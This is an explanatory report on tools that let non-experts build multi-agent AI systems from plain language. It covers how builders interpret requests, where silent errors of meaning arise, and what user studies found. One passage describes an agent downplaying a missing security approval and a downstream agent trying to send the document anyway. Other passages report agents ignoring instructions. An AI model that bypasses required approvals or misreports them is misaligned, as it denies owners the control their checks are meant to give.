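# Building multi-agent systems in plain language: what non-experts find hard, how errors of meaning go unnoticed, and how editors try to reveal them

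## What does it mean to build a multi-agent system in plain language?

To build a multi-agent system in plain language, a person describes in ordinary sentences what several software agents should do, and a tool turns the description into a system that can run. A sales manager might type that one agent should research each new enquiry, another should draft a reply, and another should check the draft against the price list. The manager writes no code, and the tool fills in the detailed instructions, connections and settings. Today the tool is usually built around a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can follow and write instructions.

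An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions towards a goal. Researchers have never agreed on one definition, but Li (2016), in *Multi-agent System Design for Dummies*, lists four properties they usually look for: an agent reacts to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing goals, works without direct supervision, and communicates with other agents or with people. Li considers the pursuit of goals the most important, because it is the main difference between an agent and an ordinary software object. In most current products, agents choose actions by calling a language model, whereas older agents followed fixed rules or searched for a plan. A multi-agent system contains several agents with separate roles, which exchange messages or results, or act in a shared environment.

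The tool produces a specification, which determines what the agents do. It may be a set of prompts (written instructions to a language model), a structured file, a logical formula, or a workflow graph (a diagram whose boxes are agents or steps and whose arrows determine what follows what, and when). A non-expert author is someone who defines agents for their own work without training in programming, AI engineering or formal logic. They can reread the description they typed, but they often cannot read the specification that the system runs.

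Suppose a shop owner types, "If a parcel has not arrived by Friday, refund the customer." The tool might generate a workflow with an arrow to a refund step that does not exist. This is a syntactic error, a fault of form, and the workflow will not start. Or the tool might generate a complete workflow that checks for missing parcels at nine on Friday morning, when the owner meant the end of Friday. It would then refund customers whose parcels arrive that afternoon, and no warning would appear. This is a silent semantic error, in which the software accepts the specification and runs it, but the result differs from what the author intended. Software can detect the missing step from the workflow alone, but detecting the wrong time requires information about what the owner meant.

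### Who defines the agents?

A tool described as "multi-agent" may let a person define several agents, or it may use several agents internally to build whatever the person asks for. Evidence about one kind of tool is easy to mistake for evidence about the other.

*ChatDev 2.0* (Yao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform on which users define the team of agents. They assemble, run and inspect a multi-agent system through a visual interface without writing code, but they still have to decide on the agents' roles, the prompts and the conditions for passing work from one agent to the next.

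*AIAP* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests a platform that mainly works the other way. A person types a request, and agents they never see turn it into a sequence of steps. In one test task, the steps were to summarise a recorded meeting, organise the summary by tasks and schedule, and email it. Participants didn't have to design a team of agents, and An and colleagues report that they remained unaware of the agents working in the background. *CHATDIFY* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer together write a workflow for Dify, a platform where users otherwise drag and connect boxes. *AgentX* falls in between. It creates a single agent for a simple request, but for a complex one, a planner splits the work into subtasks and assigns them to specialised agents, so the person gets a team without having designed it.

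Errors of meaning can arise in both arrangements, but in different places. Someone who defines a team can divide the work badly, for instance by having one agent pass on a summary that lacks the figure the next agent needs. When the agents are hidden, the system interprets the person's words several times before it produces a specification, and each interpretation can shift the meaning a little. AIAP, for example, may reword, expand or split a request before planning starts. This difference also limits what we can learn from each study. AIAP's results are evidence of how well people can convey a request to a builder, but much weaker evidence of whether the same people could coordinate five agents.

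### Building agents before language models

Agents that ordinary people could instruct came well before language models. Visual AgenTalk, which Repenning and Ambach described in 1996, was a rule language for AgentSheets, a program that arranges agents on a grid much as a spreadsheet arranges numbers. Users formed rules by dragging conditions and actions into place, and the rules of many agents together made up a simulation or a game. These users ranged from elementary school children to NASA scientists, according to *Agent-Based End-User Development*. One application advised mountain bikers. When the user said "biking", agents on a map of Boulder County fetched the local weather from the web, and one advised against a ride because the temperature was below 40 degrees Fahrenheit.

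The AgentSheets editor checked the form of the rules. If an author tried to drop an action into a box for conditions, the cursor showed that it could not go there. The editor also offered a limited check on meaning. An author could drag a single condition onto an agent, and the computer would say "false" aloud if the condition did not hold at that moment. The editor left the choice of 40 degrees to the author.

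Office software developed along a separate line. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) traces it from trigger-action programming, where an event in one online service sets off an action in another, to visual editors such as Zapier, Node-RED and n8n, which connect many steps across many services. Companies also bought larger platforms for automating business processes. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the audience for those platforms as trained end users, so a tool can take some learning even if it requires no code. Many of the platforms now include blocks that call a language-model agent, for example to draft a reply to a customer or pass a message to the right colleague.

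Goal Net Designer came closer to a multi-agent system in the full sense. Li rebuilt it in 2016 from a 2007 tool that had found only limited use in a few research laboratories, partly because users had to set up a database and a server first. Users drew goals as states, connected them with transitions, split large goals into smaller ones and gave the smaller ones to separate agents. Li hoped that less technical people could take part, since the method resembles the way people pursue goals. A validation tool checked the drawing against a set of rules and sorted any faults into errors and warnings. But in the last of the method's four phases, somebody still had to program the functions that made the agents behave as drawn.

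*Domain Authoring Assistant for Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Janghorbani, Modi and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that, unlike Visual AgenTalk and Goal Net Designer, takes sentences as input. It was built for the virtual characters of games and interactive stories. Writers usually described a character in prose, and engineers translated the prose by hand into rules for a planner, a program that searches for actions leading to a goal. The assistant automated the translation. In one sample sentence, a character called Max visits the library "only if" an exam is coming up, "after which" Max feels better informed. The software split the sentence at those two phrases and treated the three parts as an action, its condition and its effect. The team had too few labelled examples to train a model for the task, so they used grammatical analysis, hand-written patterns and a measure of how similar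 two phrases are in meaning.

From descriptions by professional writers, the assistant recovered 69 of 80 conditions and effects, got ten wrong and missed one. The ten it got wrong are more troubling than the one it missed, because a wrong condition looks just like a right one. For instance, the assistant confused Max focusing on typing with Max focusing on helping customers, and either would make a well-formed rule.

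Janghorbani and colleagues also asked 21 users to create a character of their own after a short tutorial. They rated the tool 61.2 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey on which the average score is 68. Although they could write in sentences, nine of the 21 disagreed that the tool was easy to learn, and eight thought they would need a technical person's help to use it.

### What language models changed

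The 2019 assistant depended on authors phrasing things in ways its designers had foreseen, whereas a language model accepts almost any phrasing. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) argues that once a model translates ordinary language into commands, users no longer have to remember commands or type them exactly, because they state what they want and the agent determines how to do it. This is a large gain for people who build agents, but mostly in syntax. The shop owner no longer needs to know how to write a condition, but somebody still has to decide what "by Friday" means. If the owner doesn't, the model will, possibly without flagging that there was a choice to make.

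Language models also changed the specification itself. A rule in Visual AgenTalk either fired or did not, but much of a specification today is prose, which a model interprets anew on each run, so two runs of the same agent can differ. Salesforce, a business-software company, concedes in *Agentforce Builder is Now Easier to Use* that the flexibility of language models can undermine consistency, so it lets authors mix fixed steps with prompts. For example, a fixed check might stop an agent from changing an order until the customer has supplied an email address and an order number, while a prompt governs the rest of the conversation. The check behaves the same way every time, but it may still not be the check the author wanted.

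### Builders and their users in late 2026

*AutoGen Studio* (2024) let people assemble teams of language-model agents by dragging models and skills onto agents, and agents into workflows, but its intended users were developers. In *Creatio expands beyond its no-code roots with conversational development tool*, Gillin (July 2026) described Creatio, which sells customer-management software, as the latest of dozens of business software makers to give business users tools for building agents. Gillin also noted the concern that employees will produce large numbers of overlapping or poorly controlled agents.

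These products change quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a canvas on which people laid out multi-agent workflows by connecting boxes. *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, showed a customer-service team in which one agent classified each message and others handled returns, retention and information. It also included a customer's claim that the canvas had cut iteration cycles by 70%. In June 2026 OpenAI added a notice that Agent Builder would be unavailable from 30 November 2026. OpenAI now directs people who want code to a programmers' toolkit, and those who prefer writing prompts to workspace agents in ChatGPT.

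According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an author makes a workspace agent by typing what it should do, reviewing a draft plan, changing it if necessary and having the builder produce the agent. The examples in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) are ordinary office tasks, such as scoring sales leads and drafting emails to them, preparing the month-end accounts, and checking employees' software requests against company policy. One customer, the software company Rippling, says a sales consultant built an agent without engineers, and that it does work that used to take sales representatives five to six hours a week. This is a testimonial on OpenAI's own site, with no account of how anyone measured the hours or how often the agent's briefings were right. OpenAI describes a workspace agent as a single agent that a team of people can share,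 rather than a team of agents.

Microsoft offers both in Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft's *Agents overview*, authors in the newer mode describe an agent in natural language and the system generates the configuration, while authors in the classic mode write out conversation topics, flows and branches. The classic mode remains available, but an agent made in one mode cannot move to the other. Microsoft announced in *New and improved* (2026) that multi-agent systems had become generally available in Copilot Studio. There is also a "lite" version inside Microsoft 365, and Microsoft's training material describes its audience as everyday business users with no programming experience.

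Google's product is the most literal example of a person building a team of agents by typing. In Google's tutorial *Create no code agents with Gemini Enterprise*, the learner asks for an agent that is expert in marathon supplies and logistics, then types another request to add subagents. Google's *Agent Designer* describes the tool as a way to create such agents with prompts and edit them on a canvas. The builder now has another name, and Google's *Workflow Builder overview* describes chat agents and workflows made from triggers, steps and actions, which users can still create with prompts or in a visual editor.

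The people these makers call non-experts, or simply users, differ a good deal. The *Agent Builder* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, listed developers as the users of OpenAI's drag-and-drop canvas. Research samples vary too. Janghorbani and colleagues give their users' ages, 21 to 49, but not whether they could program. The 32 participants in the AIAP study were 15 graduate students and 17 employees, including three front-end or back-end developers and a software tester. An and colleagues excluded AI specialists, and for the larger part of their study, with 22 people, they also excluded anyone with no prior experience of AI or no interest in it.

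AIAP scored 72.65 and the 2019 assistant 61.2 on the same usability scale. The difference is weak evidence of progress, because the two groups did different work and the AIAP participants watched a researcher carry out each task before they repeated it. The scale also measures how usable people find a tool, so a tool could score well while producing workflows that don't mean what their users intended. AIAP's sample leaned towards people with technical experience, so its failures probably carry over to office staff better than its successes do. A step that confuses a back-end developer is likely to confuse an accountant too, but the accountant may also struggle with steps the developer found easy.

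## How does a description become a running team of agents?

A builder has to turn one or two sentences into instructions complete enough to run, but those sentences rarely contain enough information. Most tools follow roughly the same six steps: they interpret the request, split it into tasks, assign the tasks to agents, connect the agents to tools and data, set the order and conditions of the hand-offs, and write a specification. Some tools merge two of the steps, and many let the author see only the first and the last.

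A builder has to add a lot to a description to turn it into a team of agents. Suppose the owner of an online shop types, "Refund customers whose orders are late, and check with me if it is over $200." The builder produces three agents. An intake agent finds the late orders, a policy agent works out what each customer should get back, and a payment agent sends the money.

### What the software has to fill in

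The owner hasn't said what makes an order late. It could be late when the promised date passes, when delivery takes longer than usual, or when the customer complains. "It" could mean the order or the refund, and "check with me" could mean asking for permission or just sending a notice. A new employee would ask, or would already know from watching the shop run. A builder can ask too, but many go straight to a draft. Google Cloud's instructions for Gemini Enterprise give "Prioritize messages and draft professional replies" as a sample description, which the product turns into steps, conditions and actions. The description doesn't specify which messages matter most, so either the workflow contains a ranking rule the author never gave, or a model ranks the messages afresh on every run. OpenAI's *Workspace agents* (2026), a guide for people building agents in ChatGPT, advises authors to describe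 the job, a successful outcome and any constraints. That removes some of the guesswork, but authors can only state the constraints they think of.

Next the builder splits the request into tasks. *WorkflowOps* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model divides each request into three to seven subtasks, names the ability each one needs, and marks which subtasks must finish before others can start. Ordinary code then checks the links between subtasks and breaks any loop, because the system cannot run a workflow that contains one. No code checks whether the subtasks together do what the person asked for, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this to the model. Breaking loops can also change the workflow's meaning. If the policy agent should return incomplete cases to the intake agent, that return creates a loop, and breaking it would remove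 a step the owner may want. ChatDev 2.0, the platform from Yao and colleagues, can run workflows with loops.

Splitting a description into tasks can also change its meaning, even when every task looks reasonable. *From Intent to Execution* (Athrey, Pishehvar and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMAS, a system from Cisco that writes a plan and then finds an agent for each task in it. In the paper's example, a user in Los Angeles wants to reserve a table at "the best Mexican restaurant near me". The generated plan searches for the nearest Mexican restaurant, gathers reviews and makes the reservation. If the first agent returns only one restaurant, the reviews cannot affect the choice, and the user gets the nearest restaurant instead of the best one nearby.

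How well a builder assigns tasks to agents depends heavily on the agents' descriptions. WorkflowOps converts the ability a subtask needs and each available agent's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores each agent by the cosine similarity of the two lists, which approaches 1 as the texts become more alike, and picks the agent with the highest score. If no score reaches a threshold, a model can write a new agent. But the score only measures how similar the two descriptions are. An agent described as "helps customers with refunds" could score well whether it pays refunds or only answers questions about them.

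AutoMAS adds a second stage, in which a language model re-ranks the candidates found by a quick search. On a public test set of 199 tools, one version put the right tool first for about 63% of queries with search alone and about 73% with re-ranking. AutoMAS can also take the user's preferences into account, sometimes too literally. In the restaurant example, the user asks for the best trade-off between cost and reservation time, "but not accuracy". AutoMAS picks an agent that books by phone, with an accuracy score of 0.70, over one that books online, with a score of 0.99, because the online agent costs ten cents more and takes 80 milliseconds longer. This choice follows the user's request, but the user would probably reconsider if the booking failed.

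Agents also need tools and data. The shop's order system may hold several dates for each parcel, such as the dispatch date, the promised delivery date and the carrier's latest estimate, and the meaning of "late" depends on which one the intake agent reads. Some builders can also write missing tools. *Youtu-Agent* (2025) describes a builder that analyses the request, searches a library of tools and generates Python code for any that are missing, together with tests. The tests can catch coding errors, but if the builder misinterprets the request, the code and its tests can contain the same mistake.

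Setting the conditions seems to be the hardest part. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at Microsoft, that translates rules for customer-contact centres into DAGs, or graphs without loops. One rule raises the priority of waiting US customers by 10 every ten seconds for three minutes, then ends the conversation if the matter is still unresolved. Models chose the right trigger and the right set of actions about 90 to 100% of the time. They had more trouble deciding which condition governs which action, and accuracy fell as the rules gained branches. The refund request has one explicit threshold, but the builder still has to decide whether the owner's approval comes before or after the policy agent sets an amount, and what happens to refunds that come up while the owner is on holiday.

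Some hand-offs come from other people's workflows. WorkflowOps keeps a table of how often one agent directly followed another in earlier successful runs. It estimates the probability that agent A hands off to agent B as the share of A's past hand-offs that went to B. If that share reaches a threshold and B's subtask already comes later in the plan, the system adds a link that the request did not call for. Cheng and colleagues filled their first table from about 65 synthetic workflows. In tests on coding, mathematics and question answering, removing the table lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, so past practice is a useful guide on average, but a shop with an unusual procedure may still get the usual hand-off.

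Finally, the builder writes the specification in a format that software can run. In Iyer and colleagues' system, a language model writes a short outline in YAML, a text format that shows structure mostly by indentation. A compiler, which is a fixed program, then expands the outline into the longer file that the platform needs. For a rule that covers everyone except three groups, the model lists the groups once and the compiler writes out the exclusions. With the compiler, 99 to 100% of the files were valid. Exact matches on the conditions rose from 56.5% to 79.4% for GPT-5.3-chat but fell from 87.2% to 83.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The remaining errors were mostly missing pieces and wrong values, which a format check cannot detect. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025) describes files that can run on several agent frameworks, but an error such as a wrong threshold would move with the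 file from one framework to the next.

For the refund request, the result might look like this:

```
LATE-ORDER REFUNDS (invented example)
Starts: every day at 9:00

INTAKE AGENT
  reads:      order system
  does:       lists every item whose promised delivery date
              has passed and that is not marked "delivered"
  passes on:  order number, customer, item, price
              -> policy agent

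POLICY AGENT
  reads:      the shop's refund policy
  does:       sets the refund for each item
  if the refund is over $200:
              asks the owner and waits for an answer
              owner agrees  -> payment agent
              owner refuses -> stop
  otherwise:  -> payment agent

PAYMENT AGENT
  uses:       payment service
  does:       pays the refund to the customer's card
  then:       emails the customer -> end
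```

The owner's sentence mentioned refunds, lateness and the $200. The builder added the daily schedule, the test for lateness, the policy document, the wait for an answer and the email to the customer.

### From a sentence to linked actions

AIAP, the platform from An and colleagues that hides its agents, shows in more detail how a builder interprets a sentence. Its first agent chooses between rewording the request (reformulation), adding related terms and context (expansion) and splitting it into parts (decomposition). Rewording may resolve an ambiguity the wrong way, expansion adds material the author never wrote, and decomposition can separate a condition from the action it governs. For example, if the $200 check became its own step, it could run after the payment.

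A planning agent then turns the revised request into a sequence of steps. In An and colleagues' example, a request to search Google for a certain book and then buy it becomes two steps, "searchBook" and "purchaseBook". Another agent picks out the details those steps need, such as the title, the search engine and the shop.

AIAP shows the author part of this reading. It treats nouns as data, shows verbs in bold as actions, and classes the remaining descriptive phrases as context. In the refund request, "refund" and "check" would be actions, "customers" and "orders" would be data, and "late", "over $200" and "with me" would be context. The words that determine who gets money and when the owner is consulted would therefore all be classed as context. The interface marks data in red until the author connects a source, which helps when a file is missing. It would probably not flag "late", which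 needs a definition rather than a file.

To link each step to a tool, AIAP compares the step with descriptions of the available APIs (connections through which one program uses another). It retrieves the ten closest matches, using the same kind of cosine score as WorkflowOps, and a mapping agent chooses among them. Authors don't have to know what an API is, but they also don't normally compare the ten candidates themselves.

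The author can confirm the steps before AIAP draws the workflow. An and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional security manager, Riley, who has to keep personal information out of the photos in customers' product reviews. Riley asks AIAP to review the uploaded images, check them for people, and download the results. AIAP returns a list of three steps, and Riley clicks "Apply". She drags in a spreadsheet of image links to replace the red placeholder, then swaps the download step for an email. Another agent checks that the new sequence is valid and updates the connections.

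The three steps match Riley's request, but it doesn't fully cover her job, because a photo of a parcel label can show a name and address without showing a person. Riley could notice this while reading the list, but the list gives her no particular reason to, since it repeats her idea in tidier words. Checking a restated request is better at exposing what the software misunderstood than what the author left out.

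An and colleagues' technical account also includes a later approval step. After AIAP carries out the chosen actions, an operator reviews them with the plan and either approves the plan or gives feedback, which the planning agent uses to revise the steps. This order suits a meeting summary, which is easier to judge than a plan for one, but refunds would already have been paid before the first review.

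### Between a diagram and a prompt

AIAP mostly translates sentences into a workflow, whereas AgentBuilder translates in both directions. AgentBuilder is a research prototype, separate from OpenAI's discontinued canvas of almost the same name. Liang, Barik and colleagues built it for designing a single agent that operates websites (*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, 2025), but the same approach could link the text and diagram of a larger team. The designer arranges boxes for what the agent can do, such as showing a plan, acting on a web page or asking for confirmation. The arrows between boxes have conditions. For example, in a prototype of a coffee-ordering agent, an arrow labelled "Risk" leads from web actions to a confirmation.

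When the designer clicks "Generate Prompt", a program starts at the first box and follows each path to its end before going back to try the next (depth-first search). It writes the paths out as text, which a language model expands into a detailed description. The designer can edit the description and click "Generate Flow". A model then uses the edited text to rewrite the file that stores the current diagram, and the editor redraws the diagram from the new file.

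The search follows fixed rules, but a model writes the expansion. The arrow is labelled only "Risk", so the model has to decide what counts as risky when it writes the detailed description. It may include purchases and leave out sharing an address, or the other way round. To turn the description back into a diagram, the model has to fit prose into boxes and labelled arrows. It might turn a qualification such as "unless the customer has ordered this before" into a new branch or a longer label, or omit it.

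A round trip can therefore change something that the author never edited. Suppose the refund diagram has an arrow labelled "over $200", and the expansion calls these cases "high-value refunds". The owner corrects an unrelated sentence about emails and generates the diagram again. The model still has the old file, so it may well keep "over $200", but it could also copy "high-value" from the text, leaving the owner with an approval rule that has no amount in it. The risk seems real, but its size is unknown because Liang and colleagues studied how developers prototype agents rather than how faithfully the text and diagram match.

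The diagram also gives the designer less control than it appears to. AgentBuilder assembles the designer's text into a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before it starts work. The agent then acts on that prompt, its earlier actions and the current web page. The "Risk" arrow works only as far as the model follows the sentences written about it.

### Filling in a fixed form

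Other systems, such as *ADL* (Zeng and Yan, 2025), use a more structured format. ADL is designed for customer-service staff with little programming experience. It describes each agent in named fields, which cover the agent's purpose, the information it should collect, the functions it may use, what to do if it cannot handle a request, and when to stop. There are four types of agent. Knowledge-base agents answer questions from documents, LLM agents follow instructions in prose, flow agents follow listed steps, and ensemble agents choose which of the others should respond.

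A form like this makes some omissions easier to see. If the file has no fallback for the policy agent, a reader who knows the format can ask what happens when the agent is stuck. But the fallback field is optional, so the software accepts the file without it. Somebody also has to fill in the fields, because ADL does not translate a rough request by itself. Zeng and Yan's system, MICA, converts the completed file into a Python program. The functions that look up orders or move money also have to be written in Python, so a customer-service team would still need a programmer for those.

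*LLM-Assisted Modeling of Semantic Web-Enabled Multi-Agents Systems with AJAN* (Hechehouche, Antakli and Klusch, 2025) describes an editor for AJAN, a framework for building agents. The editor turns a sentence into a behaviour tree, a stricter structure in which upper nodes control the order of events and nodes at the ends of the branches test conditions or start actions. It generates trees from only five kinds of node: the root; sequence nodes, which run their branches in order; priority nodes, which try their branches until one succeeds; condition nodes, which check whether something is true; and nodes that start an action or a ready-made behaviour.

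In one example, a user tells a robot arm to grab the blue block and stack it on the purple one if that is clear, and otherwise on the orange one. GPT-3.5, guided by 20 examples of instructions and their trees, produces an outline. In the outline, the arm grabs the blue block and then reaches a priority node with two branches. In the first branch, it checks that the purple block is clear and stacks the blue block on it. In the second, it stacks the blue block on the orange one.

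The outline nearly matches the user's instruction, except when an attempt to stack fails. Under the usual rules for behaviour trees, a priority node moves to the next branch whenever one fails, whatever the reason. If the purple block is clear but the attempt to stack on it fails, the arm will turn to the orange block, which the user allowed only if the purple block was not clear. The difference hardly matters for toy blocks, but in a payment system the same structure could send money by a second route after an error on the first.

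The editor then matches each action in the outline to something the agent can do. It looks first for the same label, then for a synonym the user has chosen before, and then for an action with a similarity score above 0.5. If all three fail, it prompts the user with a question, such as "What do you mean by 'lift'?", and a numbered list that includes "pick up", "unstack" and "none of the above". The question is specific and the answers correspond to real actions, so the user can answer without knowing the underlying code. The editor also stores the answer, which saves time but could cause a wrong match if the user later means something else by "lift".

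The editor fills in templates for actions, but a model writes each condition directly as a query to the agent's database, so conditions have less protection against mistakes. One mode lets the user inspect and change the finished tree before running it, and the other sends the tree straight to a running agent. Hechehouche and colleagues demonstrate the editor on stacking blocks and assembling a shelf, but give no figures for how often the trees match the instructions. Some researchers translate sentences into ATL (alternating-time temporal logic), a formal language for stating what a group of agents can guarantee over time.

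### What the model still decides during a run

The line "If the refund is over $200, ask the owner" in the refund specification can work in two ways that may look identical on screen. A program could compare the refund with $200 every time, or a model could read the line in its prompt and usually follow it.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model may not always follow the second kind of rule. A capable model will follow a three-step recipe most of the time, but real agents may have to obey more than twenty rules at once, and adding another sentence to the prompt cannot guarantee that any of them will be followed. If so, rules that must always hold should be enforced outside the model, leaving it only the points that need judgement. The shop could let a model write the apology to the customer while ordinary code compares the refund with $200. Approvals are obvious candidates for enforcement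 in code. But OpenAI says that when an author adds an approval by chatting with the builder for ChatGPT's workspace agents, the builder changes the agent's instructions. OpenAI also describes these agents as "more probabilistic" than traditional workflows.

Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics* describes a language that marks the boundary with symbols. An arrow introduces logic that runs the same way every time, and a vertical bar introduces text for the model to interpret, so someone who knows the symbols can tell which kind of rule the $200 limit is. In ADL, the author makes a similar choice by writing either a flow agent or an LLM agent, but the boundary is less clear. A flow agent can test whether a payment function returned "success", which is exact, or whether a customer's reply means "yes", which a model has to judge.

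| Specification | Fixed before the run | Left to a language model during the run |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBuilder prompt | The instructions and the kinds of action available | What to do next, and whether a situation is risky |
| AIAP workflow | The sequence of steps and their linked tools | The content of steps that use a model, such as summaries |
| ADL LLM agent | The instructions and the functions it may use | The wording, the order of steps, and whether to call a function |
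| ADL flow agent | The steps, standard replies and exact comparisons | Whether a customer's words meet a condition |
| Agent Script | The lines marked as logic | The response to lines marked as prompts |
| AJAN behaviour tree | The order, the actions and the database queries | Nothing in the generated tree itself |

An example from Zeng and Yan shows how much can depend on this choice. They rewrote a bank's card-blocking routine from the chatbot framework Rasa in ADL. In the Rasa version, every path ends by calling a function that updates the status of the old card. The ADL prompt includes that call for customers who decline a new card or say the address on file is wrong. For customers who order a replacement and confirm the address, it tells the agent only to say that the new card will be sent there. A customer with a stolen card could easily take that path. The function is still on the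 agent's list, so the model may call it anyway, but the prompt doesn't tell it to. The omission is easy to miss because the file is valid ADL and the conversation would sound normal.

Errors can also enter when one agent hands work to another, because the receiving agent often sees only a summary of what came before. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a document that needs a security review before it leaves the company. A reviewing agent reports that the approval is missing, the hand-off note calls this a formality, and the next agent acknowledges the missing approval but tries to send the document anyway. In the refund team, the policy agent could tell the payment agent that the owner has not answered yet, but word it so that it sounds unimportant. A separate approval field would be safer, as long as the payment service refused to pay while the field was empty.

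Moving decisions out of the model also has a drawback, because a fixed rule cannot account for circumstances that nobody foresaw. If a customer has written to say they no longer mind the delay, for example, a model that reads the message might hold the refund and ask. Zeng and Yan consider it an open question whether prose or explicit steps produce the better chatbot, and say that the field lacks a suitable benchmark for comparing them. The case for explicit steps is still strong for payments and approvals, because an owner who sets a $200 limit presumably wants it applied every time.

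## Where do people without training get stuck?

In most user studies of these tools, people with little training manage to produce something that runs. They struggle beforehand to know what the system can do and to say what they want, and afterwards to understand what it built and to judge whether it works. The owner of the online shop could have a refund team running within minutes and still face all four problems. The last two matter most for silent semantic errors, since an author who can neither read nor test the specification will not notice a wrong definition of "late".

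### Early studies of prompting

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues watched ten people who were not AI experts design prompts for a language model. An and colleagues, who designed AIAP partly in response to that study, report that the ten worked by trial and error, generalized from a single reply, and applied the norms of human conversation to the model. The participants also preferred giving instructions to giving examples, and tested only a few situations. A shop owner with the same habits would test a refund rule on one late parcel, see a refund, and conclude that the rule works.

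In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "gulf of envisioning", the distance between having an intention and expressing it so that a language model gives the desired response. They divide it into a capability gap (what can the model do?), an instruction gap (how do I tell it what I need?) and an intentionality gap (what should I expect, and how do I evaluate what comes back?). These gaps cover three of the four problems above. The fourth, understanding what was built, arises mainly with builder tools, because they produce a specification that will run again on cases the author has never seen, whereas a chatbot's answer is the finished product.

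Some of this is probably out of date. *Why Johnny can’t prompt* gives GPT-3 as its example of a language model and calls prompt-based interactions "brittle", and models have since become much better at following instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and found 6,623 reports of agents failing people who had delegated work to them. Over those 18 months, the share of reports about agents that ignored instructions or departed from the expected plan fell from about 31% to 21%, while the share about agents that wasted time or money, or stopped too early, rose. These are shares of complaints, not failure rates, and many of the posts concern coding. But they fit Mittal and colleagues' suggestion that models now follow instructions better and people respond by giving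 them bigger jobs.

People still seem to test narrowly with newer models. In *AgentBuilder*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) gave 14 people half an hour of a 90-minute session to design an agent that operates a coffee chain's website. All 14 produced at least one prototype, with an average of two or three each. They ran the agent, looked for a fault, changed the diagram or the prompt, and ran it again until it did what they wanted on at least one request. Even with a better model, success on one request doesn't show how the agent will handle another.

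All 14 participants came from one large technology company, six were software or machine-learning engineers, and only two said they had no experience of writing prompts, so they were not typical office workers. As with AIAP's participants, their difficulties are better evidence about office staff than their successes are.

### Knowing what the system can do

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) compared what companies promise with what newcomers experience. They reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold as AI agents and sorted the promised uses into operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and providing research and advice. Then they asked 31 people who had often used chatbots but never agents to complete two tasks each with OpenAI's Operator or a competitor, Manus. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute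 talk, and decide how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The participants used ready-made agents rather than defining their own, but they faced a similar problem when they typed their first request.

Many people did not know what the agent could do or what it needed from them. Operator had no built-in slide-making function, so it asked people to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought they had to make the slides themselves and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Others expected too little of the agent. One assumed they had to supply source material, and was surprised when the agent did the research and organised it into slides. Some people typed only the first step, planning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote long prompts to prevent every mistake they could imagine.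 Shome and colleagues call this hesitant guessing "prompt gambling".

A visual editor can help by listing the available parts. One of Liang and colleagues' participants, a software engineer who worked on generative AI, found that the limited set of boxes in AgentBuilder made it easier to write clear instructions. But a human-factors engineer found the options "dumbed down" and, when the agent failed, could not tell whether anything else could be changed.

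A list of parts also leaves out their limits. Several participants gave their agent a drop-down menu and found that the menu offered only a few of the shop's products. Only one, a product manager, worked out that this was caused by the tool's prompt and by how much of the web page the agent could see at a time. The refund team could have a similar problem if its connection to the order system returned only the first hundred orders. Some customers would never get their refunds, even though the box labelled "order system" would look the same.

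People may also simplify their requests to suit the software. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024) trained 21 people aged 18 to 72 to program a household robot by speaking a command and sketching a route on a tablet. One participant chose whichever version of a task they thought would be easier for the robot. A program made this way can match the request exactly and still fall short of what the person wanted.

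### Saying what one wants

A participant in Shome and colleagues' study described the problem with unstated information: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Another was annoyed that the agent chose accommodation without asking how many beds or what view they wanted. Several wanted to pick their own flights because each of their preferences depended on the others. For instance, someone might accept an extra stop for frequent-flyer miles, but not late at night. Such preferences are hard to write down in advance, even though they are easy to apply to a list of flights.

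The first version of AIAP added a different burden, because people had to divide a job into separate inputs themselves. In the first stage of their study, An and colleagues had 22 participants repeat three tasks they had been shown. Besides the meeting summary, participants turned a paper into translated bullet points with extra references, and marked which images in a list showed people. The tasks came with set prompts, such as "Translate to Korean", so participants had little to word themselves. They reported a low workload, averaging 17.26 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, where lower scores are better. The score for mental demand was higher, at 25.0, which An and colleagues attribute partly to the need to split tasks up. One participant said that dividing tasks so precisely could be difficult for people who are not developers.

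In response, they added a planning agent that splits long prompts automatically. This saves some work for the author, who may then overlook how the software divided the job.

In the second stage, ten new participants built a service of their own choosing without a demonstration. Some wrote short commands in sequence, as they would in an automation tool, while others wrote one long description, as they would for a chatbot. One of the latter felt uneasy because the text seemed too open-ended to specify a service. This unease was reasonable because AIAP accepts either style and doesn't show how much it has inferred.

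Stegner and colleagues found that people disagreed about how much the software should guess. Their robot tool, Tabula, fills in missing actions and objects. If someone asks for the groceries to go in the kitchen, it adds the step of picking them up in the garage and chooses a cabinet for them. Eleven of the 21 participants welcomed these additions and 13 objected to them, with four people doing both. Only one of the seven who said they knew no programming language welcomed them. That group is too small to settle whether beginners prefer more automation, but the result doesn't suggest that they do. One participant reasoned that if they had to tell the tool about a teddy bear on the floor, they should also have to tell it about the cabinet on the wall.

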